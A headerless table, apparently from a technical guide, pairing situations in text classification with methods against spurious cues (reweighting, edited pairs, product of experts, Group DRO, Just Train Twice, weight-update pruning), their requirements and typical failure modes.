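| Known cue, many exceptions in the data | Balance or weight the training texts | A cue label for every text | The model memorises the rare group |
| Few exceptions, or unknown irrelevant words | Add edited pairs | Editors and checks on their work | The edits introduce new cues |
| The kind of cue is known, but not which texts have it | Product of experts | A simple model that captures the cue and little else | The main model loses useful evidence |
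| Group labels for the whole training set | Group DRO | Strong regularisation | Overfitting to small groups |
| Group labels for a small validation set only | Just Train Twice | Two training runs | Mislabelled texts gain weight |
| Few examples, but a rule that is easy to state | Use the intended and misleading rules in the loss | Two carefully worded rules | A narrow rule excludes valid cases |
| One model must follow many classification prompts | Train on related tasks, then on general instructions | Labelled data from those tasks | The model keeps applying an old rule |
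| Weights available, but no data | Keep the largest directions of the fine-tuning update | The base model's weights | No clean fix if training taught only the shortcut |
| Queries only, known cue | Delete the cue, or average over edited copies | All the cue's values and a reliable editor | Poor calibration and a misplaced threshold |
| The word is part of what the label means | Leave it, and test negation and other contexts | Knowledge of the task | The model still ignores context |
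| The link is stable and errors on exceptions do little harm | Leave it, and label a random sample every month | A budget for labelling | The link breaks between checks |
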